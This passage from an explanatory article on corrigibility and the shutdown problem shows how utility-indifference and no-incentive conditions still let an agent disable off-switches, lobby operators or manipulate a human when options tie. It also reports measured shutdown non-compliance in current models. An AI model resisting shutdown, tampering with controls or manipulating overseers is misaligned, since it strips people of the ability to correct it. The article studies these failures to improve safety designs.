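# How randomised choice lets an agent pass no-incentive tests for corrigibility and still sometimes resist shutdown

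## The shutdown problem and what corrigibility results claim

Corrigibility is an artificial agent's disposition to accept correction from the people who run it, even when it could avoid it. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a warehouse robot or a language model that controls a computer. The crudest correction is to switch the agent off, and much of the theory studies only that case, which is called the shutdown problem.

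Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the notion of corrigibility in *Corrigibility* (2015), where they set out four requirements. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other agents. Soares and colleagues thought that most goal-directed agents would fail these requirements by default, because an agent usually achieves its goals better if it keeps running. The AI researcher Stuart Russell makes the same point with the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off.

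In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) narrows the problem to shutdown. He asks for an agent that (1) shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, (2) does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and (3) otherwise pursues goals competently. Each condition rules out a trivial way to meet the others. A program that does nothing meets the first two but is useless. An agent that prefers being shut down meets the first, but it may misbehave on purpose so that someone will press the button. The problem arises only for agents with some influence over whether they are shut down. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, raises no difficulty because it has no information that people could turn it off and no means of stopping them.

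Thorstad (2026) disputes this framing in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He refers to shutdown requests instead of a button, limits the problem to specified circumstances, and drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to invite shutdown. He also argues that the existing arguments for the problem's difficulty need substantial extra assumptions, for instance about how much weight an agent's other goals, such as respect for human wishes, carry against self-preservation. That dispute is about how strong a motive future agents will have to resist shutdown. Whichever side is right, there is a narrower question about what an agent will do if its designer has removed that motive.

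### An agent that can Allow or Resist

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every situation, or state, the agent can face. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards), defines it this way. A deterministic policy gives one action probability 1 in every state. A randomised policy gives more than one action a positive probability in at least one state.

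Suppose an agent is halfway through a job when its operators send a shutdown request. It can Allow, which means stopping, or Resist, which means disabling the off-switch and trying to carry on. Finishing the job has a utility of 10, where utility is how good an outcome is by the agent's own measure. Being shut down has utility *c*, which the designer sets. Resisting works nine times in ten, and otherwise the operators shut the agent down anyway.

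The expected utility of an action is the utility of each possible outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome given the action, and summed:

EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

For the two actions this gives

EU(Allow) = *c*

EU(Resist) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × *c* = 9 + 0.1*c*

If the designer gives shutdown no value, so that *c* = 0, Resist is worth 9 to the agent and Allow is worth 0. If the designer sets *c* = 12, Allow is worth 12 and Resist 10.2, but the agent would also gain by provoking a shutdown nobody intended, since it gets only 10 for finishing. Assuming that resisting or provoking shutdown doesn't itself reduce the agent's reward, only *c* = 10 removes both motives, and at that value Allow and Resist are worth the same. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that too low a reward for shutdown gives the agent an incentive to prevent the button press, and too high a reward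 gives it an incentive to cause one.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility from any starting state. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses expected reward instead, but the difference doesn't matter here. The chapter notes that any policy that gives positive probability only to the best available actions is optimal, so there can be more than one. With *c* = 0 the only optimal policy is to Resist, and with *c* = 12 the only one is to Allow. With *c* = 10, always allowing, always resisting and deciding by coin toss are all optimal.

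Mixed and stochastic policies randomise at different points, which matters once an agent faces more than one shutdown request. Suppose the operators send a request every evening for ten days and restart the agent each morning. An agent with a mixed policy draws one complete plan at the start, so it tosses a coin on the first day and then either allows every shutdown or resists every one. An agent with a stochastic policy draws at each step, so it tosses the coin again every evening. Both agents resist with probability one half on any given evening, and five times in ten on average. But the agent with the mixed policy has a one in two chance of never resisting during the ten days, while the agent with the stochastic policy has a chance of 1 in 1,024. A probability of resisting therefore means little unless we know whether it applies to one request or to a whole series.

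### Two ways to have no preference

The tie at *c* = 10 is one way for an agent to have no preference between two options, and decision theorists recognise another. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) illustrates the difference with a customer who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. The shop then adds chocolate chips to the mint, and the customer likes this better than plain mint. The two ways of having no preference differ in whether the customer now prefers the mint with chips to the pistachio.

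If the customer now prefers the improved mint, and any improvement to either flavour, however small, would also have created a preference, the customer was indifferent. If the customer still has no preference between pistachio and the improved mint, there was a preferential gap, a lack of preference that survives some improvement or worsening of one of the options. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* calls the improved version of an option a sweetening and the worsened version a souring. An agent with at least one preferential gap has incomplete preferences.

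An agent that maximises expected utility can be indifferent but cannot have a gap. If pistachio had the same utility as both mint and mint with chips, then mint with chips could not have a higher utility than mint. Some philosophers doubt that real gaps exist even in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the standard argument for them to cases like Joseph Raz's example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career would still not settle the matter. It also lists the replies that one career may be better without our knowing which, that "better" may be vague and have borderline cases, and that the careers may be "on a par", a fourth relation distinct from better, worse and equal. Thornley doesn't need to settle this dispute, because he uses "preference" as a technical term for a pattern of choice,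 and a machine can certainly have that pattern.

A small change in payoffs can end an agent's indifference to shutdown. If the job in the example becomes worth 11 instead of 10 while *c* stays at 10, Resist is worth 0.9 × 11 + 1 = 10.9, and the agent again has a motive to resist. A preferential gap between being shut down early and being shut down late would survive this change, which is why Thornley wants agents to have such gaps between possible lives of different lengths.

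Whether a lack of preference, sturdy or fragile, settles what the agent does depends on how preference is defined, and Thornley has used more than one definition. His 2024 journal article starts from weak preference (roughly, "at least as good as"). An agent that weakly prefers each of two options to the other is indifferent, and an agent that weakly prefers neither has a gap. He then assumes that the agent reliably does not choose an action if it strictly prefers another available action to it. The assumption does not determine how the agent chooses among the remaining actions.

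In the POST-agency paper, Thornley counts an agent as preferring X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X when offered the two, and as lacking a preference if and only if it would choose between them stochastically. By this definition, an agent with no preference between Allow and Resist will sometimes resist when offered exactly those two options. (His case that such agents are safe rests on making resistance disadvantageous enough that the two options are not simply tied.) He acknowledges that other writers take an agent without a preference to stick with the status quo. If the status quo were to comply, that agent would allow every shutdown. So "the agent has no preference about being shut down" can describe an agent that never resists or one that resists half the time.

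### Having no incentive to resist, and not resisting

The ambiguity was there from the start. Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function U, the rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and listed five things that it would have to do:

1. give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button;
2. give it no incentive to prevent the pressing;
3. give it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the pressing;
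4. give it an incentive to build other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise lead it to maximise the utility function that the programmers wrote for its ordinary work.

The demand about shutting down requires a positive incentive, while the demands about preventing and causing the press require only that the agent have no incentive to do either. Thornley's second requirement also covers preventing and causing the press, but it is about conduct, requiring that the agent *does not try* to do either. In the Allow/Resist example with *c* = 10, the agent has no incentive to resist, but it may choose by tossing a coin and so may still resist.

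Soares and colleagues had a good reason to target incentives. They thought that leaving the motive in place and blocking or penalising the bad behaviour would be hopeless against a capable agent. In their view, a penalty for deception gives the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading its programmers that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception, and a program that runs such a search is dangerous even if its makers expect the search to fail. They wanted a system that "never experiences such incentives in the first place". An agent that is merely indifferent has no reason to run the search, which is an improvement, but a weaker safeguard than having a reason not to run it.

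Under a no-incentive condition, the agent gains nothing, by its own measure, from a given kind of misbehaviour. In the example, this condition is the inequality EU(Resist) ≤ EU(Allow). A behavioural guarantee is a claim about what the agent will do: that the probability of Resist is zero, or that it is at most some stated figure. If the inequality is strict and the agent maximises expected utility, the guarantee follows, because Resist is never among the best actions. If the two expected utilities are equal, the no-incentive condition still holds, but maximising expected utility no longer rules out Resist.

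The best-known formal results describe when an agent will resist shutdown. Thornley proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed. He concludes that, to be sure an agent will leave the button alone, we must be sure that it violates at least one of these conditions. That is necessary but may not be enough, because nobody has yet proved that an agent that violates a condition won't interfere with the button.

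Later definitions vary in strictness. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that the agent never attempt to block a shutdown that its human principal wants, which it formalises as some other action always dominating blocking. This constrains the agent's conduct by making resistance worse than another action, not merely no better. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) instead counts a shutdown problem as solved if the agent's expected utility *to humans* is not negative. Because this test uses an average, an agent can pass it and still sometimes resist. Suppose compliance is worth 1 to the operators and resistance is worth −50. An agent that resists once in a hundred requests then scores 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, and passes. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens when the agent does resist.

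Evaluators of present-day systems can observe how often a model fails to comply with shutdown requests. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted such requests into recorded coding sessions and gave seven current models a way to check that each request came from the trusted operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of responses on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions taken from real developers' work. Averaged over all the wordings of the request, the highest rate for any one model in any of these settings was 11.7%, for the open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B. The same model reached 18.2% in the developers' sessions when the request was a plain instruction to stop. These rates don't show that the models chose at random between equally good options. The design called for one response from each model to each combination of task, wording and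 moment, so the rates mix chance within a situation with differences between situations, and many of the non-compliant responses stated a wish to finish the work or a doubt about the request's authority. But the results do show that a useful guarantee would have to be about a rate. An operator who reads that a model "has no incentive to resist" will want to know whether it resists never, one time in a thousand or one time in two, and if the agent's options are tied, the no-incentive condition is compatible with all of these. What else must hold before one can conclude that the agent will not resist, or will do so only with some small and known probability?

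## Why a tie permits any probability of resisting

What the agent will do depends on which of its optimal policies it follows. Call a policy safe if it never gives Resist a positive probability, and unsafe otherwise, so that even an agent that resists one request in a million has an unsafe policy. A result about corrigibility might then establish any of these claims:

- Some optimal policy is safe.
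- No unsafe policy does better than every safe policy.
- Every optimal policy is safe.

Applied to whole policies, the no-incentive condition says that no unsafe policy does better than every safe one. If there are finitely many states, actions and time steps, an optimal policy always exists, and the condition is equivalent to some optimal policy being safe. If a safe policy is optimal, no policy does better than it, so the condition holds. Conversely, if the condition holds and an optimal policy is unsafe, some safe policy does at least as well, so that safe policy is optimal too.

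The claim that every optimal policy is safe implies the other two claims but does not follow from them. In the Allow/Resist example with *c* = 10, always allowing and always resisting are both optimal, so the other two claims hold and this one fails. Someone who knows only that the agent follows an optimal policy can conclude that it will never resist if, and only if, every optimal policy is safe.

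### Mixtures of optimal policies

A tie between two policies brings a whole range of others with it. Suppose that π₁ and π₂ are both optimal, with expected utility V*, and that an agent follows π₁ with probability λ and π₂ with probability 1 − λ. Its expected utility is

λV(π₁) + (1 − λ)V(π₂) = λV* + (1 − λ)V* = V*

so the mixture is optimal too, whatever the value of λ.

This argument covers mixed policies, and it also covers stochastic ones if the agent can observe the full state. In that case, π₁ and π₂ both choose only from the best actions in every state, so switching between them never leads to a worse action. Without full observation, the argument can fail for stochastic policies. Suppose a door opens to the code 11 or 22, and the agent forgets the first digit right after typing it. An agent that picks one of the codes at the outset always gets in, while an agent that tosses a coin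 for each digit fails half the time.

In the Allow/Resist example, an agent that resists with probability *p* has expected utility

*p*(9 + 0.1*c*) + (1 − *p*)*c* = *c* + 0.9*p*(10 − *c*)

At *c* = 10 the second term is zero, so the agent gets 10 whatever its probability *p* of resisting. At *c* = 10.01 the total is 10.01 − 0.009*p*, so only *p* = 0 is optimal, while at *c* = 9.99 it is 9.99 + 0.009*p*, so only *p* = 1 is optimal. A perfect maximiser's probability of resisting therefore drops from 1 to 0 as *c* rises past 10, and expected utility theory doesn't determine this probability at exactly 10.

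As Thornley notes, a fully observed Markov decision process (the standard model of an agent that acts step by step and can always tell which state it is in) has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so the agent never needs to randomise. Other optimal policies may still be randomised, and the deterministic one isn't necessarily safe, since always resisting shutdown is deterministic. If the agent can't always tell which state it is in, there may be no deterministic optimal policy. Thornley cites a 1994 result by Singh and colleagues that in some partially observed problems every optimal policy is stochastic.

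A designer could add a rule that the agent breaks ties in favour of Allow. That would work if the agent reliably followed the rule, but the guarantee would then come from the rule and not from the absence of an incentive.

A similar puzzle arises in matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone), both players show each side with probability one half. But against an opponent who does this, heads wins as often as tails, so a player would do just as well by showing heads every time and has no incentive to use the equilibrium probabilities. The probabilities are one half because an opponent who noticed any other pattern could exploit it. If an agent faces a tie between Allow and Resist and has no opponent to exploit its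 pattern, that constraint on *p* is absent too.

### What it means to lack an incentive in a causal diagram

Much of the formal work on agents' incentives uses causal influence diagrams. These are graphs of a decision problem, with nodes for the agent's decision, its utility and the other variables, and arrows for causal influence. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. Her decision affects attendance, which affects the results.

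They define two kinds of incentive. There is a control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, a situation can arise in which expected utility would change if X alone took the value that some other decision would have given it. The lecturer can have a control incentive on attendance, but not on how many students are ill, because her decision doesn't affect that. There is a response incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some change to X would change the decision. The definitions also cover randomised policies, since the decision may depend on a chance variable of its own.

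*Agent Incentives* (2021) develops the same two ideas and calls the first an "instrumental control incentive". *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) restates the definition of that incentive, which again applies to "all optimal policies". The word "all" makes the absence of an incentive a weak claim. If an incentive to respond to X means that every optimal policy responds to X, then its absence means only that at least one optimal policy does not.

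When an agent has no incentive to respond to something, the formal definition implies only that the agent has an optimal policy that ignores it. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, a plain-language introduction to the subject by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes a Mr Jones who decides whether to water his lawn, knowing the weather forecast and whether the newspaper came that morning. It concludes that his decision "will not respond to changes to the newspaper", which is a stronger claim than the definition supports. On a mild day, when the grass will be equally green either way, he could water if the paper came and not otherwise, and lose nothing.

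The difference matters more when the decision is about people. One application Carey and colleagues discuss is counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision not depend causally on a protected attribute such as race or gender. If a hiring program has no response incentive on gender, at least one optimal policy ignores gender, but another optimal policy may always pick the man when two candidates are equally qualified.

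We want the agent to respond to shutdown requests, but even a response incentive doesn't guarantee that it will comply. The incentive means that every optimal policy reacts to the request in some way, which could include disabling the off-switch. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the graph alone can show only whether an agent has an incentive to respond, not whether it will respond appropriately.

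In the Allow/Resist example, the control incentive on shutdown disappears only at *c* = 10, where the two actions tie and the agent may resist with any probability. Let X be whether the operators end up shutting the agent down. At *c* = 0 the agent resists, and it would do worse if X took the value it would have under Allow, so there is a control incentive on X. At *c* = 12 the agent allows every shutdown, but there is still a control incentive, because the agent would do worse if X took the value it would have under Resist.

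Researchers who want to remove a control incentive usually mean the incentive to control the shutdown request, not the shutdown itself, since they don't want the agent to influence whether people ask it to stop. The same reasoning applies to the request, so an agent that neither gains nor loses by influencing it may still do so.

### When unmotivated behaviour is harmful

Farquhar and colleagues state this limitation clearly. They study "delicate" parts of the environment, such as a user's political beliefs, which are easy to harm deliberately and hard to write a suitable reward for. They propose rewarding the agent only for effects that don't run through the delicate part. This removes the control incentive, but they warn that it makes the agent safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable system to a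 puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it at random.

One example from Farquhar and colleagues is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path would give 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary reward-maximising agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues instead score each plan as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. The short path then earns nothing, so the agent gains nothing by pushing, and they report that a deterministic agent always takes the long path.

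But pushing the person in, though pointless, doesn't reduce the agent's expected reward. In the listed payoffs, pushing gives a reward of 0 and does not end the run, so an agent that pushes the person in and means to take the long path afterwards can still expect a reward of 1. These payoffs include no penalty for delay, so the two plans are tied, and going straight to the long path is an optimal policy here but not the only one.

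They also tested an agent with a one in ten chance of acting at random at each step, a common way to make a learning agent explore. This agent sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident, and then deliberately took the short path because the person was already in the water. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after a penalty of 11 for pushing, which implies that it pushed the person in about one run in twenty. An agent that explores like this will sometimes take a strictly worse action, so it can behave unsafely even if every optimal policy is safe.

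In a second experiment, a simulated recommender system chose topics for users who became more interested in whatever it showed them. Removing its incentive to change their preferences slowed the drift but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that an example can show that a system is unstable, but that stability seems hard to prove and is an empirical matter of degree.

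How often an agent that chooses at random will disable its off-switch depends on the options it chooses between. If disabling the switch took fifty precise movements of a robot arm, an agent that picked each movement at random would almost never manage it. But if the agent picks from a short list of plans it can carry out competently, and disabling the switch is one of them, it will often disable the switch. More capable agents are closer to the second case, because they can carry out a complicated act of resistance after a single choice to resist.

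### Weak and strict corrigibility

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has proposed formal definitions of weak and strict corrigibility. An agent is weakly corrigible to a new policy if at least one of its optimal policies lets people install the new one, and strictly corrigible if every optimal policy does.

In his example, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C, for ten steps and gets a reward that depends on where it ends up. At the start it can disable correction and then go wherever it likes. If it does not, people will install a policy that takes it to A. Suppose the agent likes A best. It can get there either by accepting correction or by disabling it and walking to A, so it is weakly but not strictly corrigible.

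We would also like the agent to accept correction if people want to send it to B or C. Weak corrigibility to all three corrections requires each of A, B and C to be at least as good as the other two, so all three must have the same reward. But then every policy is optimal, including every policy that disables correction. *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?*, a discussion of Turner's analysis, treats this constant reward as the only exception to his result that broad corrigibility conflicts with maximising expected utility in this environment. ("VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose axioms characterise agents that maximise expected utility.) The exception is of little use, since an agent with a constant reward has no reason to choose one action over another.

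One participant objects that the proof works only if utility depends only on the final state. If it can also depend on how the agent got there, a designer can make disabling correction strictly worse than accepting it. That is right, and it removes the tie between those two actions, but other ties can remain. Another commenter imagines a human who will correct the agent at the second step anyway. At the first step, the agent could manipulate him into making the correction and then erase his memory of the manipulation, leaving the end result unchanged. An agent that cares only about results rates manipulating him and leaving him alone equally, and so "chooses between them randomly and sometimes ends up manipulative". Turner agrees that manipulation is still weakly optimal here, and that this doesn't fit the spirit of strict corrigibility. To break this tie as well, the designer would have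 to penalise manipulation itself, which requires a way to recognise it.

*Human Control* avoids the problem in its definition of obedience, which is about conduct. If H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown and S = 0 means that the agent has shut down, an agent is obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

where "do" indicates that we set the request from outside and see what follows. A policy that resists with any positive probability of success fails this test, however the agent values the outcomes. Carey and Everitt point out that a behavioural definition is also easier to test, because it doesn't require access to the agent's internals. They consider only deterministic policies, to keep the analysis simple, but this doesn't make ties harmless. When they work out what a utility indifference scheme would achieve, they have to assume that *every* policy that is optimal at the agent's first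 decision leaves the human able to recognise when to request shutdown. The strong claim enters as an assumption, and someone would have to establish it separately for a real agent.

The language of incentives remains common. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes the open problem as constructing goals that "do not incentivize" ignoring, avoiding or sabotaging shutdown requests. The abstract of its conference version makes a stronger claim about the paper's own proposal, which is that the resulting goals give the agent an incentive to *allow* people to override an action midway. If that incentive is strict, an optimal agent will allow the override.

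### Why trained agents choose at random

All this would matter less if agents tended to settle ties in favour of compliance. Ordinary training gives them no push in that direction.

Many learning agents are trained by policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the agent's parameters in whatever direction increases expected reward. Suppose a single parameter θ controls the probability of resisting, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and write *R* and *A* for the expected rewards of Resist and Allow. Expected reward is then *J* = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*A*, and its slope is

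d*J*/dθ = *p*(1 − *p*)(*R* − *A*)

If *R* = *A*, the slope is zero at every value of *p*. An untrained agent usually spreads its choices over the available actions, so *p* might start near one half, and in a tie the gradient doesn't change it. Real algorithms estimate the slope from a sample of the agent's actions, which adds noise. Many subtract the average reward from each reward before making the adjustment. In the Allow/Resist example with *c* = 10, every run gives a reward of exactly 10, so the adjustments are zero once the estimate of the average is accurate. Without this subtraction, each run reinforces whichever action the agent took, and *p* can drift at random towards 0 or 1.

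Some training methods go further and reward randomness directly. They add an entropy bonus, a payment for being unpredictable, so that the agent doesn't stop exploring too early. With two actions, the agent maximises

*J* + τ[−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)]

where τ sets the size of the bonus. In a tie, *J* is the same for every *p*, so only the bonus matters, and it is largest at *p* = 1/2. The coin toss, which was one optimal policy among many, is now the only one. With more than two tied actions, the bonus is largest when the agent chooses each of them equally often. If there is one way to allow shutdown and nine distinct ways to resist it, all with the same expected reward, the agent will resist 90% of the time. (Making resistance costly lowers this probability, but with an entropy bonus it never reaches zero.)

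Language models randomise for a different reason. The network computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate program then draws one at random. The usual formula gives every token a positive probability, so unless the program discards the unlikely ones, any reply has some chance of appearing, including one that begins to disable a shutdown script. A model may therefore resist on rare occasions without anything like a tie, even when it is much more likely to comply.

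Operators can switch this randomness off by having the program always take the most probable token. The model will then do the same thing whenever it gets exactly the same input, provided the hardware and software add no other randomness. But if complying and resisting were nearly tied, a tiny difference in their probabilities now determines which one the agent does, and an agent that used to resist half the time in that situation may resist every time.

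## Schemes that make the agent indifferent to shutdown

A fixed value for shutdown, such as *c* = 10 in the Allow/Resist example, equals the value of carrying on only until the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues imagine, for instance, that the agent wins the lottery. Utility indifference is a family of schemes in which the agent recalculates the value of shutdown as its prospects change, so that the two values stay equal.

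### The correction term

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed the first such scheme. He imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI that turns against humanity. An ordinary AI would have a reason to seize the detonator first, and Armstrong removes this reason by changing how the AI values the explosion. Let X be a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives if X = 1 and does nothing if X = 0. If *u* is the AI's original utility function, the new one is

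v(ω) = u(ω) if X = 0

v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) if X = 1

Here ω is a possible world. E₁ and E₀ are the sets of worlds that share its history up to X, with X = 1 in E₁ and X = 0 in E₀. U is a set's probability-weighted average utility. Suppose the AI expects 10 if the explosives don't go off and 0 if they do. If they go off, the formula subtracts 0 and adds 10, so the AI expects 10 either way. Armstrong proves that an AI that maximises *v* makes the same decisions before X whatever the probability that X = 1.

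Soares and colleagues adapt the idea to a shutdown button. In their model the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. A normal utility function U_N scores its ordinary work and a shutdown utility function U_S rewards it for shutting down. The combined function is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + *f* if somebody does

and the correction term is

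*f* = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

where both expectations depend on the agent's first action. Suppose that finishing the job is worth 10 under U_N, and that after a press U_S gives 1 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on. Then *f* = 10 − 1 = 9. An agent that sees the press gets 1 + 9 = 10 if it shuts down and 0 + 9 = 9 if it doesn't, so it strictly prefers to shut down. If the value of the job rises to 11, *f* rises to 10 and shutdown is worth 11 as well, so winning the lottery no longer gives the agent a motive to avoid the press.

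So the tie comes while the agent can still affect whether anybody presses the button, and it is gone once the agent has seen the press.

### What a small cost or benefit does

Suppose the programmers will press the button with probability 0.3 if the agent leaves it alone, and the agent can cut a wire and reduce this to 0.01. Then

EU(Leave) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10

EU(Cut) = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10 = 10

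The agent values the two actions equally, so if it chooses at random among its best actions, it will sometimes cut the wire. Soares and colleagues prove that their agent won't give up any utility to change the probability of the button being pressed. Their proof doesn't settle what the agent does when it can change that probability without giving up utility.

But cutting the wire will usually change the value of the agent's ordinary work at least slightly. Call this change *k*. The correction term changes to match, so an agent that cuts the wire with probability *p* has an expected utility of 10 + *kp*. If cutting takes a moment that the agent could have spent working, and *k* = −0.01, the only optimal policy is never to cut the wire, whereas if cutting helps with the work, and *k* = 0.01, the only optimal policy is always to cut it. For an agent with complete preferences, randomising between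 the two is optimal only when *k* is exactly 0.

*k* can be positive even if the agent has no wish to avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent makes paperclips, and the programmers press the button with a remote-controlled metal arm. If the arm is the easiest metal to get, the agent will turn it into paperclips, and the programmers will no longer be able to press the button. They could add a penalty for damaging the arm to U_N, but they installed the button because they don't fully trust U_N. And if the penalty exactly offset the value of the metal, the agent would face a tie again.

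Armstrong expected side effects to work in our favour. He argued that an indifferent AI that turned against humanity would "most likely" leave the detonator alone, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail. In effect, he claimed that *k* is usually negative, which is plausible because seizing a detonator takes effort and rarely brings any other benefit. But this depends on the AI's circumstances and doesn't follow from his theorem, and the metal arm is an exception.

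The size of a penalty makes no difference to a perfect maximiser, but it matters to an agent whose choices are partly random. Take an agent trained with an entropy bonus of weight τ = 0.1. If the penalty for cutting the wire is 0.01, the agent's best policy cuts it with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.01/0.1)), or about 47%. If the penalty is 1, the probability falls to about 1 in 22,000.

A larger penalty for cutting the wire also leaves more room for error in the balance, as Soares and colleagues point out. Suppose the designer gives shutdown a fixed value *c*, as in the earlier example, and cutting the wire rules out a press. Leaving the wire alone is worth 7 + 0.3*c*, and cutting it is worth 10 minus the penalty. If the penalty is 1, the agent leaves the wire alone as long as *c* is above about 6.67. If it is 0.01, *c* must be above about 9.97.

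By Thornley's theorem, an agent that would rather the shutdown button not be pressed will try to prevent the press, however slight its preference. But in Thorstad's restatement, one of the theorem's assumptions is that the agent cares only about the resulting prospects, not about whether it has manipulated the button. Thorstad notes that some natural responses reject this assumption. For example, an agent might dislike tampering for its own sake.

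### Motives that the correction term creates

The correction term also gives the agent new motives. The agent's expected utility is E[U_N | no press], so before a press it plans as if the press will not happen. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the coin will have landed heads whenever the button is not pressed. The agent then expects 10, so it strictly prefers to build the arm. If an arm already existed that pressed the button on heads, the agent would want to remove it.

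The scheme still fails if the two utility functions have fixed weights, say 75% and 25%, whatever the actual chance that the button is pressed. As Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia-style article on these schemes, explains, the agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as though it had a 75% chance of winning.

A second problem is that the agent has no incentive to make the machines it builds stoppable. Suppose it writes the control software for some heavy machinery, and U_S gives −100 if the machinery keeps running after the shutdown button is pressed. The correction term becomes 10 − (−100) = 110, which cancels the loss exactly. The agent therefore won't spend even a second on making the machinery stoppable, and if stoppable and unstoppable software take the same effort to write, it has no preference between them.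 Arbital attributes this to the minus sign before U_S in the correction term and advises "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) designed a different correction term and tested it in simulation. His agent runs a car factory and can build ten cars per time step. A petrol car earns a reward of 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 after that. An electric car always earns 1. People press the button after six steps unless the agent lobbies them to press it earlier or later. In a step when it lobbies, the agent builds only nine cars.

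Without a correction, the agent lobbied for a later press at every positive level of lobbying power Holtman tried. He could stop this by manually raising the reward for electric cars after the press, but of the seven values he tried at one level of lobbying power, only 2.0 worked. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one.

Holtman's correction term avoids this tuning. At the moment of the press, the agent receives

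*f* = V_N − V_S

where V_N is the reward it could expect from then on if it kept its normal goal, and V_S is the reward it could expect under its shutdown goal. Both start from the situation at the press, so the calculation doesn't go back to the action before it or suppose that no press happened. With this term the agent never lobbied at any of the five levels of lobbying power shown, from 0.2 to 5 steps of delay or advance per action.

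This result applies when each act of lobbying gives up a car worth 2. In another simulation, the agent could press or disable the button at the third step, and Holtman varied how much doing so affected production during that step.

| Production while interfering, relative to normal | Optimal behaviour of the corrected agent |
|---|---|
| 0.98 or 0.99 | Leaves the button alone |
| 1.00 | Leaves it alone, presses it or disables it |
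| 1.01 or 1.02 | Presses it or disables it |

The probability of each action at 1.00 depends on how the agent breaks ties, which Holtman handles in three ways. He defines the agent as picking one of the best actions "in a way that is left undefined". His simulator lists every tied action and gives no probabilities. For his proofs he needs a deterministic rule, so the agent first looks for a tied action that preserves its reward function, and then takes, for example, the shortest command, using alphabetical order if necessary. This rule makes the agent predictable, but the agent would disable the button if that were the shortest command. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks safety goals above the task, and its main theorem covers every optimal policy, so the theorem doesn't depend on a rule for ties.

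Holtman proves that, before anyone presses the button, his corrected agent acts exactly like an agent that has only the normal goal. The proof doesn't settle whether that agent would interfere with the button, so he relies on engineering to discourage interference. The button should be built so that interfering with it uses up resources the agent could put to better use. In one design, an operations centre keeps sending the agent signed permission to continue, and people stop the agent by ceasing to send it. To disable this button, the agent would have to crack the encryption or steal the key. Holtman thinks such measures are usually not very difficult, though he warns that a clever attacker might still create a situation in which the agent benefits from interfering. The measures have to ensure that, in every situation the agent meets, it would lose more by interfering than it could gain.

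Holtman also simulated a version of the coin toss. The agent can gamble on making either twenty cars or none, and if it loses, a small arm that it has built for free presses the button. With a correction term modelled on that of Soares and colleagues, the agent gambled at every chance of winning Holtman tried, from 30% to 70%. With Holtman's own term, it declined at 30% and 40%, valued both options equally at 50%, and gambled at 60% and 70%. This agent no longer builds the arm to manage the news, but it ignores the arm when deciding whether to gamble, so it can still cause the button to be pressed as a side effect of a favourable bet.

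The correction also leaves the agent indifferent to whether subordinate machines can be stopped. When it could build a second assembly line, it had no preference between a version with a stop function and one without, which cost the same. Holtman tried two ways to break this tie. Adding a large penalty for situations in which the shutdown goal would go badly made the agent build the line with the stop function. Scaling the correction term down to 90% had the same effect, but the agent then also lobbied to delay the button press.

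### The off-switch game

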